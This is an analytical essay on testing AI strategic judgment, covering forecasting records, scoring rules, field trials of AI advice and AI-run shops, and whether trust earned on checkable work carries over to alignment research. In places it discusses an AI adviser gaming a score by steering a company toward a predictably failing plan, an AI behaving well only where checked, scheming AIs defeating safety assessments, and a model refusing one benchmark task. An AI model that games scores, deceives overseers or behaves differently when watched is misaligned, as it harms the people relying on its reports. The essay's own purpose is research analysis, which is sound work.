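In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Sempere (2023) suggests that short-term forecasters may pick up habits that mislead them about the long term. Expecting slow change is a good rule for the next six months but may be a bad one for the next 25 years. Some of the tournament's results fit his suggestion.

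| What happened | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% chance | 8.6% chance |
| Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024 | $4.50 | $3.50 |
| Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 | 0.32 million | 0.60 million |

In each case the superforecasters expected less change than the experts did. As a result, their forecasts were further off than the experts' on AI but closer on climate technology. Whether expecting less change improves accuracy therefore depends on how fast a field is moving.

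Superforecasters have continued to underestimate AI. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with the following 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. The Millennium Problems are seven mathematical problems with million-dollar prizes, including the Riemann hypothesis.

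A good forecasting record in one field may not carry over to another. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked on the *AI 2027* scenario, wrote a detailed forecast of AI up to 2026. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) finds that he was mostly right about the technology, including the shift from chatbots to agents, but mostly wrong about politics and culture, where he expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided along ideological lines. One person's forecasts are a small sample, but a company that wants advice on regulation should still ask for a forecasting record in that field.

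### Forecasts that took 25 years to score

Few long-range forecasts are good enough to learn from. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* looked for studies of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, and every study it found had serious problems. Many forecasts were too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted that "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases would be available in 2000, which could mean a universal vaccine or several ordinary ones. Forecasters rarely stated probabilities, and often nobody had planned to check the results. Most questions in the project that identified the superforecasters covered only one to six months. In that project, though, superforecasters were roughly as accurate a year before a question closed as four months before, which suggests that their skill may decline slowly as forecasts reach further ahead.

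The best long-range evidence comes from experts whom Tetlock questioned in 1988 and 1997. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scores these experts' forecasts of which countries would openly become nuclear powers and which borders would change within 5, 10 and 25 years. The table gives average Brier scores (lower is better). The "base rate" forecast gives every country the same probability, equal to how often the event actually happened. Nobody could have known that figure in advance, so this forecast is hard to beat.

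| Question | Years ahead | Experts | Non-experts | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Forecasting 25 years ahead was clearly possible on these questions. Nuclear experts gave an average chance of 72% to the countries that became nuclear powers within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for non-experts. Experts on borders had no such advantage over non-experts at any time horizon. *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes* (2023), a commentary on the study, suggests that well-informed outsiders can miss something important about nuclear proliferation because it is technical, while anyone who reads the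 news can follow a border dispute.

This mildly supports the idea that accuracy on near questions carries over to far ones, because the experts who had an advantage at ten years kept it at 25. But only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and the nuclear results depend on three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea). Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, so the results are a poor guide to fast-moving ones.

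The forecasters of 1997 also estimated the chance of nuclear war. Nuclear experts thought it less likely than non-experts did over 10 and 25 years, and they scored better because no war happened. The two groups' longer-range estimates were nearly the same: 29% and 30% over 50 years, and 40% and 42% over 100 years. As in the 2022 tournament, knowing who had the better record didn't help choose between distant forecasts. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the experts would have scored 0.85 and the non-experts 0.73 (lower is better), so one rare event would have reversed their ranking.

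### What would happen under each option

A strategist needs to know what would happen under each option, but a company can observe only the result of the option it chooses. Even a perfectly accurate forecast of what follows each choice can lead the company to choose the wrong option.

Suppose a company enters many foreign markets, half of them easy and half hard. It can enter alone or with a local partner, and a partner always improves its chances.

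| | Chance of success alone | Chance of success with a partner |
|---|---|---|
| Easy market | 80% | 90% |
| Hard market | 20% | 40% |

The managers can tell which markets are hard, so they enter 90% of the easy ones alone and take a partner in 90% of the hard ones. An AI that can't tell easy markets from hard ones studies the company's history and forecasts a 74% chance of success if the company enters the next market alone, and 45% if it takes a partner. Both forecasts match the actual success rates, so the AI builds up an excellent record. But if the managers concluded that they should always go alone, their overall success rate would fall from about 60% to 50%. Always taking a partner would raise it to 65%.

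The forecasts are misleading because the choice is a sign of how hard the market is. In Alexander's political example, a bad economy can help the opposition win an election and then continue afterwards, so an accurate forecast may link an opposition victory to a bad economy even if the victory does no harm.

One reply is to ask the AI about more circumstances. If it makes separate forecasts for easy and hard markets, it will recommend a partner in both. Ten yes-or-no circumstances have 1,024 combinations, which people could hardly work through but an AI can easily. This works only if the list includes whatever influenced the choice. If the managers rely on a hunch they never wrote down, the forecasts will still be misleading.

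AI systems also have to be good at conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else does. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year earlier and found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to in November 2026 expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters. The institute is also using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what would have happened, though the game is much easier to predict than the world.

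### Scoring advice that affects the choice

Forecasts are harder to score when they influence the decision. Suppose an AI believes that plan A has a 50% chance of success and plan B has a 10% chance. The company always takes the plan with the higher stated chance, then gives the AI a Brier score for its forecast of that plan.

| Stated chances | Plan the company takes | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
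| A 50%, B 10% (honest) | A | 0.25 |
| A 0%, B 10% (dishonest) | B | 0.09 |

The AI scores better by steering the company towards the worse plan, B, because B's failure is easier to predict. Developers who trained an AI adviser on this score would teach it to recommend plans that predictably fail.

In 2010, Othman and Sandholm found a score that removes this incentive. In *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, Chen and Kash (2011) worked out which scores reward honesty for any way of choosing between options. If the company always takes the plan with the highest stated chance, *q*, the AI should get 2*q* − *q*² points when the plan succeeds and −*q*² when it fails. This score, where higher is better, equals a bonus of 1 for success minus the Brier score. The honest AI's expected score is now 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 points, and the dishonest one's is 0.1 − 0.09 = 0.01.

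But the AI can still state any chance below 50% for the rejected plan. The AI gets the same score whether it puts B's chance at 1% or 49%, so the company can't tell whether the decision was close. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring method gives the AI a positive reason to be honest about every option if its forecasts completely determine which one the company takes.

The solution is to choose partly at random, so that every option has some chance of being tested. In one of Chen and Kash's examples, the company takes each plan with a probability proportional to its stated chance of success. It would take A five times out of six and B one time in six, which lowers its overall chance of success from 50% to about 43%. Taking B only one time in 100 would lower it by just 0.4 percentage points. But in the theorem, part of the score is divided by the probability of taking the plan, so that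 part would count 100 times as much when the company took B. Luck would then have more influence on the AI's record.

Random choice also solves the problem with the partners, because it would send them to easy and hard markets alike. A company can easily choose at random between two advertisements, but few governments would choose an industrial strategy by lottery, and they would learn very little from one draw every ten years.

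Chen and Kash also assume that the adviser cares only about its score. An AI that preferred one plan might accept a lower score to get that plan chosen.

### Which questions to ask

A strategist has to find the options and work out which uncertainties matter. Forecasting benchmarks and tournaments don't test this, because they supply the questions. Suppose a company is choosing between two plans, one worth £10 million and the other £12 million. A perfect forecaster can add at most £2 million by identifying the better one. Someone who thinks of a third plan worth £30 million adds at least £18 million, but no forecasting score would measure that contribution.

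Good Judgment says that no benchmark measures skill at working out what to ask. In its trials, AI systems wrote questions that relied on nonexistent data, left it unclear what would count as a yes, and missed the political context that makes a question useful. The trials took place no later than spring 2026, so the findings may not apply to current systems.

Some questions can be given a monetary value. In the earlier example, a battery factory would gain £100 million if a subsidy survived and lose £60 million if it didn't. If the chance of survival is 60%, building is worth £36 million on average. If the company could learn the subsidy's fate before deciding, it would build only when the subsidy survived, and its expected gain would be £60 million, so the answer is worth up to £24 million. A question whose answer couldn't change the decision is worth nothing, however accurately someone answers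 it. A board could test an AI's questions this way, but it would have to trust its own estimates of the gains and losses.

The most important questions may also be the hardest to score. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy asked its staff to forecast the results of their work. Most of their forecasts were imprecise, because it was nearly impossible, or far too much work, to state precisely the factors that mattered most to a grant. A track record that includes only precise questions would leave those factors out.

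People may also think of good questions while making their own forecasts. Harford argues that much of the value of a planning exercise comes from experts and decision makers thinking together about the future. A board that gets its forecasts from an AI may have better numbers but lose some of the discussion in which somebody might have suggested another plan.

### Training on short questions

Developers who want a higher forecasting score have good reason to train on questions that resolve quickly, because these provide the most feedback. Good Judgment points out that developers now know the kinds of dataset questions used in ForecastBench and where the answers come from, while the superforecasters of 2024 saw them for the first time. As of April 2026, most of the benchmark's resolved questions had the shortest horizons.

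Training on short-term questions can leave a system badly wrong about the long term without hurting its score. Suppose a certain kind of upheaval has a 2% chance each year. One forecaster gives the correct probability, and another always says 0%.

| | Six months ahead | 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| True chance | 1% | 40% |
| Average Brier score of the correct forecaster | 0.00995 | 0.24 |
| Average Brier score of the forecaster who says 0% | 0.01005 | 0.40 |
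| Independent questions needed to tell them apart | about 3,100 | about 48 |

Training an AI on six-month questions would do almost nothing to discourage it from assuming that upheavals never happen, and that assumption would be disastrous in a 25-year plan. The success of the no-change formula in the 2022 tournament suggests that this is a realistic danger, although it isn't evidence that any particular system has learned to assume this.

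The logarithmic score, which Tetlock and colleagues recommend for catastrophic risks, would help. It is −ln(*f*), where *f* is the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. If the true chance is 1%, a forecaster who says 0.1% has an expected Brier score less than 1% worse than one who says 1%, but an expected logarithmic score about 25% worse. Developers would still need enough questions for some of the rare events to happen.

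### Checks that don't wait for the outcome

Some forecasts can be checked without waiting for the outcome, because they can contradict each other. If someone thinks nuclear war has a 1% chance of happening each year, constant and independent from year to year, they should put its chance over a century at 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If they put it at 5% instead, at least one of their beliefs must be wrong.

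Tetlock and colleagues used this rule to check their experts' forecasts. A forecaster who gives an event a 20% chance within five years should give it 36% within ten and 67% within 25. One who says 50% and 80% departs from the rule by 13.5 points on average. The experts' forecasts departed from it by about 8 points. Nuclear experts came closest to the rule in one comparison and were also more accurate, but a formal test found no significant link between expertise and consistency. The rule may also be wrong for a particular risk, because it assumes the risk stays constant and some dangers grow over time.

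Inconsistent forecasts can show that a forecaster is bad, but consistency isn't enough to show that one is good, since someone who gives every event a 0% chance at every horizon is perfectly consistent.

People can also look for early signs of a distant outcome. Suppose an AI warns a company that regulators will turn hostile in six years, and the directors think the warning is as likely to be right as wrong. They agree on three independent signs that might appear within a year, such as a public inquiry. Each sign has an 80% chance of appearing if the warning is right and a 40% chance if it is wrong. Each one that appears doubles the odds that the warning is right, so all three together would raise them to 8 to 1. Tetlock and colleagues propose that rival schools of thought agree in advance how much each result should change their minds, which makes it harder to explain away a failure later.

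The 80% and 40% figures are themselves judgments, and they could be as misleading as a bad surrogate endpoint in a drug trial. Testing them requires cases where we know both the early signs and the final outcome. The next group of questions from the 2022 tournament will resolve in 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute plans to use them to study how accuracy over about three years relates to accuracy over five to eight years.

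### What a forecasting record supports

A good forecasting record is evidence that someone can estimate the chances of similar events over similar periods. This is a strategic skill, and it matters most when people already agree on the options and the value of each outcome. For example, a decision about whether to buy extra inventory before a vote on tariffs may depend almost entirely on the chance that the tariffs pass.

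The battery factory decision depends on more than the subsidy forecast. If the AI correctly puts the subsidy's chance of survival at 60%, the company should build. But suppose the directors have overlooked the cost of cleaning up the site, and the loss without the subsidy would be £200 million instead of £60 million. The break-even point rises from 37.5% to about 67%, and building loses £20 million on average. The AI's forecast is just as accurate in both cases, so the directors can't use its record to tell whether the loss has been estimated correctly.

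A board could therefore get the 60% figure from an AI with a strong record and estimate the gains and losses itself. If the board commits in advance to building whenever the AI's figure is above the break-even point, it has delegated the final choice to the AI, but only between options that people have already found and valued.

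## What happens when AI judgment on business, policy and research is tested by results

The most direct way to test an AI's judgment is to let it make or advise on real decisions and then measure the results. Researchers have done this with small businesses and with AI experiments. They have also checked AI predictions about which ventures would raise money and what economic programmes would achieve.

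### Advice to small businesses in Kenya

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial of an AI adviser, run in 2023 with 640 small business owners in Kenya. Their businesses ranged from fast-food joints to poultry farms. Half the owners could ask an assistant built on GPT-4 questions over WhatsApp, and it usually replied with three to five suggestions. The other half received a standard business guide, because earlier research had found that such guides make almost no difference. The median owner was 26 and had been in business for a year. Four in five had never used generative AI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*.

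The researchers surveyed the owners four times over the next two months and combined their revenue and profits into one index. On average, the AI made no detectable difference. One estimate in the working paper was a gain of 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16, which is consistent with a small benefit but not a large one.

The researchers had decided in advance to compare stronger and weaker businesses. In the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the AI. Owners of businesses that had been doing well may have gained more than 15%, though this estimate is less certain.

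Owners of weaker and stronger businesses asked the AI similar questions and got similar advice, about two dozen suggestions each, but they acted on different parts of it. Among the weaker businesses, 39% of owners without the AI mentioned discounts or advertising when describing recent changes, and access to the AI raised that share by about 12 percentage points. Owners of stronger businesses picked suggestions that suited them, such as a new detergent for a car wash or another source of power during blackouts.

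This fits the information-gap argument, since the owners who most needed advice seem to have been the worst at telling good suggestions from bad ones. But stronger businesses may also have had more money to act on good suggestions. Two months is also a short time, since a price cut lowers revenue at once but may win regular customers later. Because the owners always made the final choice, the trial doesn't show what would have happened if the AI had chosen and carried out a suggestion itself.

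No owner could have discovered these effects alone. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups normally takes about 390 businesses in each. Otis and colleagues needed fewer because they had surveyed everyone three times beforehand and could adjust for how each business was already doing.

### Picking ventures

Investors often wait years to learn whether they backed the right company, but a crowdfunding campaign has a result within weeks. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested predictions about 30 American technology projects that were raising money on Kickstarter in autumn 2025. Each AI model compared every project with every other, in both orders, and predicted which would raise more, making 870 comparisons in all. A group of 346 managers split the same comparisons among them. Three people with MBA training and experience in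 fields such as investment banking and consulting each ranked all 30 projects. The models and the people all worked from the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words.

The last column of the table compares the money raised by each evaluator's five favourite projects with the money raised by the five most successful projects.

| Evaluator | Correlation with the true ranking | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top-five money |
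|---|---|---|---|
| Best AI model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
| Best of the three investors | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers, combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Worst of the three investors | 0.04 | 52% | under 50% |
| Random choice | 0 | 50% | 19% |

With only 30 projects, the gap between the best model and the best investor just misses the usual standard of statistical significance (*p* = 0.063). The best of about 20 models will also tend to look better than it is. But several versions of GPT-5 scored between 0.67 and 0.71, so the result doesn't depend on one model's lucky score. The three investors were students or recent graduates, and leading venture capitalists might have done better.

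Whether the managers or the best investor showed better judgment depends on the measure. The investor ranked the projects more accurately overall, while the managers put pairs in the right order little more often than chance. But the managers' favourites raised far more money, so an investment fund would prefer their list. One project raised about $482,000, or 41% of the top-five money, so placing it correctly matters a great deal.

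Claude models ranked near the bottom of the AI models despite doing well on most common benchmarks, so general ability was a poor substitute for a track record on the task. When Csaszar and colleagues repeated the test with 26 other projects and no human evaluators, the models were slightly less accurate and their ranking was only moderately similar to the first one.

Gans assumed that AI strategists would do best where data are plentiful, and that people would keep an advantage in novel situations. The Kickstarter projects were new, which counts a little against that assumption, but the models had probably read about many similar campaigns. Money pledged is only a proxy for success, since it doesn't show whether a company delivered its product or survived. The evaluators also judged projects they had no part in, whereas a company that chooses its own product has to make it, and its rivals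 may respond.

### Businesses run by AI

When an AI runs a business, its decisions can be judged by their results. In 2025, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs let a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic reports that the shop lost money, partly because employees persuaded Claude to sell tungsten cubes far below cost. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that the experiment grew into AI-run stores and cafes within a year.

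An AI called Luna runs a shop in San Francisco. *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store* put the shop's early revenue at $2,000. Backlund, a founder of Andon Labs, said that Luna could handle each task separately, such as buying stock and setting prices, but that turning a profit might need "a strategic element". Schäfer reported in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* that the shop was still losing money in September 2026. A visitor found no customers there, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

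In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models also come up with the business idea. By early December 2026, eight of their businesses, including Same Day Funeral Programs and Translated by Tomorrow, had together made 11 sales and lost $1,142. These eight may not be typical, and many human founders also lose money at first. The losses would show that AI is worse than people only if people with the same money and time did better.

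A single shop also provides very little evidence, because it may fail for reasons such as a bad location. Suppose 50% of new shops run by people make a profit in their first year, compared with 30% of those run by AI. Reliably detecting that difference would take about 90 shops of each kind.

Simulations make it easy to test AI judgment repeatedly. In Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a benchmark that Andon Labs created, an AI runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, managing stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers, some of them hostile. Its score is the average of five such runs. Csaszar and colleagues cite another study, by Allen and McDonald, in which AI models beat human decision makers in a business simulation. But the designers of a simulation decide in advance which choices succeed, and they include only the problems they think of. Slashdot reports that *Wall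 Street Journal* reporters manipulated a real AI-run vending machine into giving away all its stock.

### Designing experiments

Judging a scientist's research taste normally takes years of results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures one part of it in days. It sets eight open-ended AI research tasks, on subjects such as selecting training data and modelling human preferences, and scores each attempt numerically. The person or AI being tested only proposes experiments and interprets the results. The same separate AI agent writes and runs the code for everyone, so programming skill makes little difference. An attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip, or after 120 hours in total. At least two of the 24 human experts tried each task, and the best human attempt is the standard for that task.

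Jaffe and Sherburn measure the AI's experimental efficiency by dividing the expert's computing time by the AI's. Each time is the number of hours that side needed to reach the lower of their two final scores. The side that finished with the lower score counts as needing all 40 hours. These two invented cases show the calculation.

| | Expert's final score | AI's final score | Expert's hours to the lower score | AI's hours to the lower score | AI's efficiency |
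|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI finishes ahead | 100 | 150 | 40 | 20 | 2 |
| AI finishes behind | 100 | 70 | 10 | 40 | 0.25 |

They combine the tasks with a geometric mean, so being four times as efficient on one task and a quarter as efficient on another averages to 1. They compare models far below the experts' level with the experts indirectly, through models in between.

Claude Opus 5.5 had an efficiency of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The interval is wide mainly because results varied greatly between tasks, and Opus 5.5 refused to do one of the eight.

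Efficiency measures how fast the AI matches an expert's result, so an efficiency of 2.3 doesn't mean that its final results were 2.3 times as good. Since December 2025, the best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months, while their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only about every 15 months.

They also depend on having a score to aim at. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of the tasks, which is closer to ordinary research, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts never tried the harder version, so their efficiency might have fallen too.

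Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and it found none with a component new to the research literature. The experts' submissions had none either, so these tasks may not reward invention within 40 hours of computing. The best experts did have a clear advantage, because they began by measuring how much results varied by chance and later ignored improvements smaller than that. At least one leading model rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance.

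Choosing a direction for a whole field includes choosing the problem, whereas each TasteVal task supplies the problem, and scoring an attempt typically takes less than ten minutes. Two research directions, such as better training data and a theory of why training works, have no common score. To test a choice between them by its results, several groups would have to pursue different directions for years, then agree on what their discoveries were worth.

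Researchers have tried proxies instead. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. On this test, an AI with better judgment than the experts would lose marks for disagreeing with them. *LLMs Don't Have Superhuman Research Taste* uses how quickly papers gather citations, which favours methods that other researchers can quickly reuse over ideas that take a decade to matter.

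### Predicting what a policy will do

In a randomised trial of a policy, researchers choose at random who gets the programme. An AI that predicts the trial's result is therefore predicting the programme's effects, unlike the AI in the foreign-markets example.

In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave AI models the published plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, and asked the models how large the effects would be. The studies' results first appeared in 2026, after the models' training data ended, and the models had no access to the web. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

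The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, faced 862 of these questions, from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, which is 0.8 points on a test whose scores have a standard deviation of 15. That sounds tiny, but most of the effects were small too. Taking the square root of the average squared error gives a fairer comparison:

| Forecast | Typical error, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
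| GPT-6 Astra | 0.15 |
| The average effect in the other papers | 0.19 |
| No effect | 0.20 |

The AI forecasts are clearly informative, but they leave much of the variation unexplained. Some of the remaining error is noise in the trials. The models also estimated their own uncertainty fairly well. For five of the six, the ranges meant to contain 80% of the results contained between 75% and 83%.

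Vivalt has no human forecasts of the same effects, so can't say whether the AI did better than an experienced official would have. Vivalt also began with about 14,100 questions and excluded most of them because they had no clear match in the finished papers. This may have made the AI's task easier, if studies with detailed plans are the easiest to predict.

*Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* compares GPT-4 with human forecasters. GPT-4 simulated the participants in 70 American survey experiments, and the simulated effects were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, though consistently too large. On 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that test many treatments at once, GPT-4 was less accurate but still comparable to pooled experts. However, people's survey answers may be a poor guide to what they do after a law changes. *Simulating Public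 Opinion* describes a test on 319 field experiments. GPT-4 picked the right outcome about 78% of the time but did worse on studies of gender or of non-Western countries. Those experiments were already published, so some of the results may have been in its training data.

No government acted on the AI's forecasts in any of these tests. A trial of AI advice to governments would have to resemble the Kenyan one. Researchers could offer the advice to 100 of 200 town councils, chosen at random, and then compare a figure that all 200 record, such as the cost of collecting rubbish.

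### What made these judgments testable

Several judgments that people call strategic had results within months. The UK's choice of eight sectors shows what many larger decisions lack by comparison.

| Judgment | Separate cases | Common measure | Wait for a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to improve a small business | 640 businesses | Revenue and profit | Two months |
| Which venture will raise more | 30 projects | Money pledged | Weeks |
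| Which experiment to run next | 8 tasks | Score on the task | At most five days |
| Which eight sectors to favour | 1 country | None that isolates the policy's effect | Ten years or more |

Repetition came from pooling many people's decisions. If 1,000 companies that each enter three foreign markets in a decade used the same AI, they would provide about 300 results a year. The companies would have to share those results, and some of them, preferably chosen at random, would have to go without the advice. Otherwise researchers could confuse the AI's effect with differences between the companies that wanted it and those that didn't.

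Vivalt's method also shortens the wait for results. Because an AI's training data stop at a known date, researchers can test it on later events that have already happened. In principle, they could train a model only on texts from before 2000 and score its 25-year forecasts today. Keeping later information out would be difficult. Even Vivalt's study had to exclude papers whose findings had appeared earlier, and models recognised some of those papers' results.

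These cases don't show that most strategic judgments are testable, because researchers chose them partly for their quick results. They also differ in how much strategy they involve. How well many choices fit together is central to Van den Steen's account of strategy. The profit of a whole business reflects that fit, but a prediction about one venture or one policy leaves it out. AI has done worst in the tests that measure whole businesses, the Kenyan trial and the AI-run shops. But the Kenyan adviser used a model from 2023, and the shops had no human-run shops for comparison, so the poor results may have little to do with strategy.

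## Whether trust earned on checkable work carries over to uncheckable work

An AI might judge 10,000 software patches well and still choose badly when a drug company asks it which diseases to work on. If success on checkable work is good evidence of how the AI will do on uncheckable work, the company can start with patches and give the AI more authority as its record grows. Otherwise, even after years of using the AI, the company will have almost no relevant evidence about whether to trust it with the hardest decisions.

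How strongly a record supports trusting an AI depends on how an untrustworthy AI would have done on the same tasks. Suppose the company thinks an AI has a 50% chance of being trustworthy on work nobody can check, and the AI then completes 300 checkable tasks without a fault. If a trustworthy AI would always do this, but an untrustworthy one would fail 1% of such tasks, the untrustworthy one would have only a 5% chance of completing all 300. The odds that this AI is trustworthy therefore rise to about 20 to 1. But if an untrustworthy AI would work just as carefully wherever someone could check, the odds stay even however many tasks the AI completes.

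An AI that is good with patches could fail at choosing which diseases to pursue because it lacks the skill. It could also have the skill but be dishonest or badly calibrated, for example by presenting a guess as a firm conclusion or leaving out a weakness that nobody else would find. Or it might not share the company's aims, and favour diseases where early results look impressive. Skill, honesty and shared aims may not all carry over from one task to the other, so each needs its own evidence. An expert who eventually checks the work can judge the AI's skill. Comparing what the AI said it did with what it did tests its honesty. Evidence about its aims comes mainly from what it does when it could act differently without being caught.

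### Research that people check by arguing about it

AI alignment research is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. It is a good case to study because it could be extremely valuable, parts of it have no good test, and researchers already propose to delegate much of it to AI. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it.

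| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | They see whether a score improves | Reducing how often a model cheats |
| Normal science | They use experiments, predictions and mathematical proof | Finding out whether training a model to write insecure code makes it misbehave elsewhere |
| Conceptual research | They think and argue about it | Deciding whether a set of experiments shows that a new AI is safe |

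The same kind of thinking can fall into different categories. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could test it with experiments and mathematics.

He is fairly optimistic about delegating the experimental part of alignment research. Biologists and physicists have long been able to agree on which work is good, and experiments on AI models are faster than experiments on cells. He is more worried about conceptual research, since philosophers and political thinkers often still disagree after long debate.

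Experimental research could help people evaluate conceptual research. If AI matched the best human experimenters, it could test a huge number of ways to check conceptual work. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reach those results. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see which methods help readers find them.

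Carlsmith adds that companies face similar problems when they want AI to devise business strategies or cure cancer, so they will spend heavily on solving them. The AI also only needs to match the best human researchers, which makes its work easier to evaluate than a superhuman AI's. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build such an AI without major conceptual advances.

He also sees limits to these comparisons. A company can repeat a failed training run, but it may not get to correct a mistake in the argument for releasing a dangerous AI. Companies might also have to train AI on checkable work until it is far more powerful before it can do uncheckable work well, and that added power would make it more dangerous if its aims are wrong.

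### Errors that nobody intends or notices

Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) are less optimistic. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that delegating alignment research to AI could produce convincing but wrong safety assessments even if no AI is scheming (pursuing a hidden goal).

Their argument rests on fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria for success and which humans misjudge in systematic ways. Experimental research, in Carlsmith's sense, includes many such tasks. An AI that tests another model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, build a situation that might provoke them, and interpret what happens. A reader can confirm that the code ran correctly without knowing whether those choices were sensible. How far to share Carlsmith's optimism therefore depends partly on how much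 judgment an ordinary experiment requires.

Training on human approval makes the remaining mistakes harder to find. Suppose a set of reports contains 50 mistakes that reviewers would notice and 10 that they wouldn't. If training removes 45 of the noticeable mistakes and none of the others, reviewers will find 90% fewer mistakes, but they will miss 10 of the 15 that remain.

AI makes mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make, so reviewers may not look for them. In one of Bowkis and colleagues' examples, an AI doing research names the file for a scheming test "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. AI can also produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry.

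In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 led them to abandon it. Physicists could be wrong about this for decades without serious harm, but an overconfident safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous AI before anyone discovered the error.

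Even correct research can add up to a wrong assessment. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with evidence that a new AI isn't scheming. Suppose the assessors start at even odds, and each paper's result is 90% likely if the AI isn't scheming and 30% likely if it is. If the papers are independent, the chance that the AI is scheming falls to about 1 in 59,000.

Now suppose all ten papers rely on one theory of how AI models behave. The theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, and if it is, a scheming AI would produce equally reassuring results. The chance of scheming is then about 1 in 11, and a hundred more papers based on the same theory wouldn't lower it, even if the results in every paper are accurate. Human researchers share assumptions too, but copies of one AI also share their training and probably many of their blind spots.

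Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how often such errors occur in alignment research. Their argument is strongest for the final assessment, where someone has to combine all the evidence and can't safely wait to see whether the answer was right.

### What an AI would have to be like

In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), Greenblatt asks what would have to be true before people let AIs do nearly all safety research and make the strategic decisions about it. The AIs must not be scheming and must let the people officially in charge correct them or shut them down. They must also apply their abilities faithfully to huge, open-ended tasks whose results nobody can check. This takes skill at messy conceptual problems, foresight about dangers, and good strategic judgment in fields with little feedback.

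The AIs must keep all these qualities throughout the work, which Greenblatt imagines being done by thousands to hundreds of thousands of copies working together for months, each at perhaps 50 times human speed. He thinks they should be about as acceptable for this work as a diverse group of fairly virtuous human safety researchers.

He doesn't think the first such AIs need to be perfect, because they could make their successors wiser and better aligned. If they start out good enough, he guesses they would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a small or moderate lead over competitors, such as one month. People could also keep some decisions for themselves. If an AI met every condition except good strategic judgment, people could keep making the strategic choices until a later AI had that judgment.

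Greenblatt proposes several ways to test for these qualities:

- Give the AI a problem from a field that experts understand well, after removing the answer from its training data.
- Ask it to reproduce unpublished conceptual research. He suggests using work by MIRI and CLR, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI.
- Put it in situations where it could easily get away with bad behaviour.
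- Ask it to forecast events without ever having trained it to forecast. A good result would suggest that it applies its abilities well to unfamiliar work, but training it on forecasts would weaken that evidence.
- Train several versions with better or worse checking, then compare them on tasks that are harder to check.

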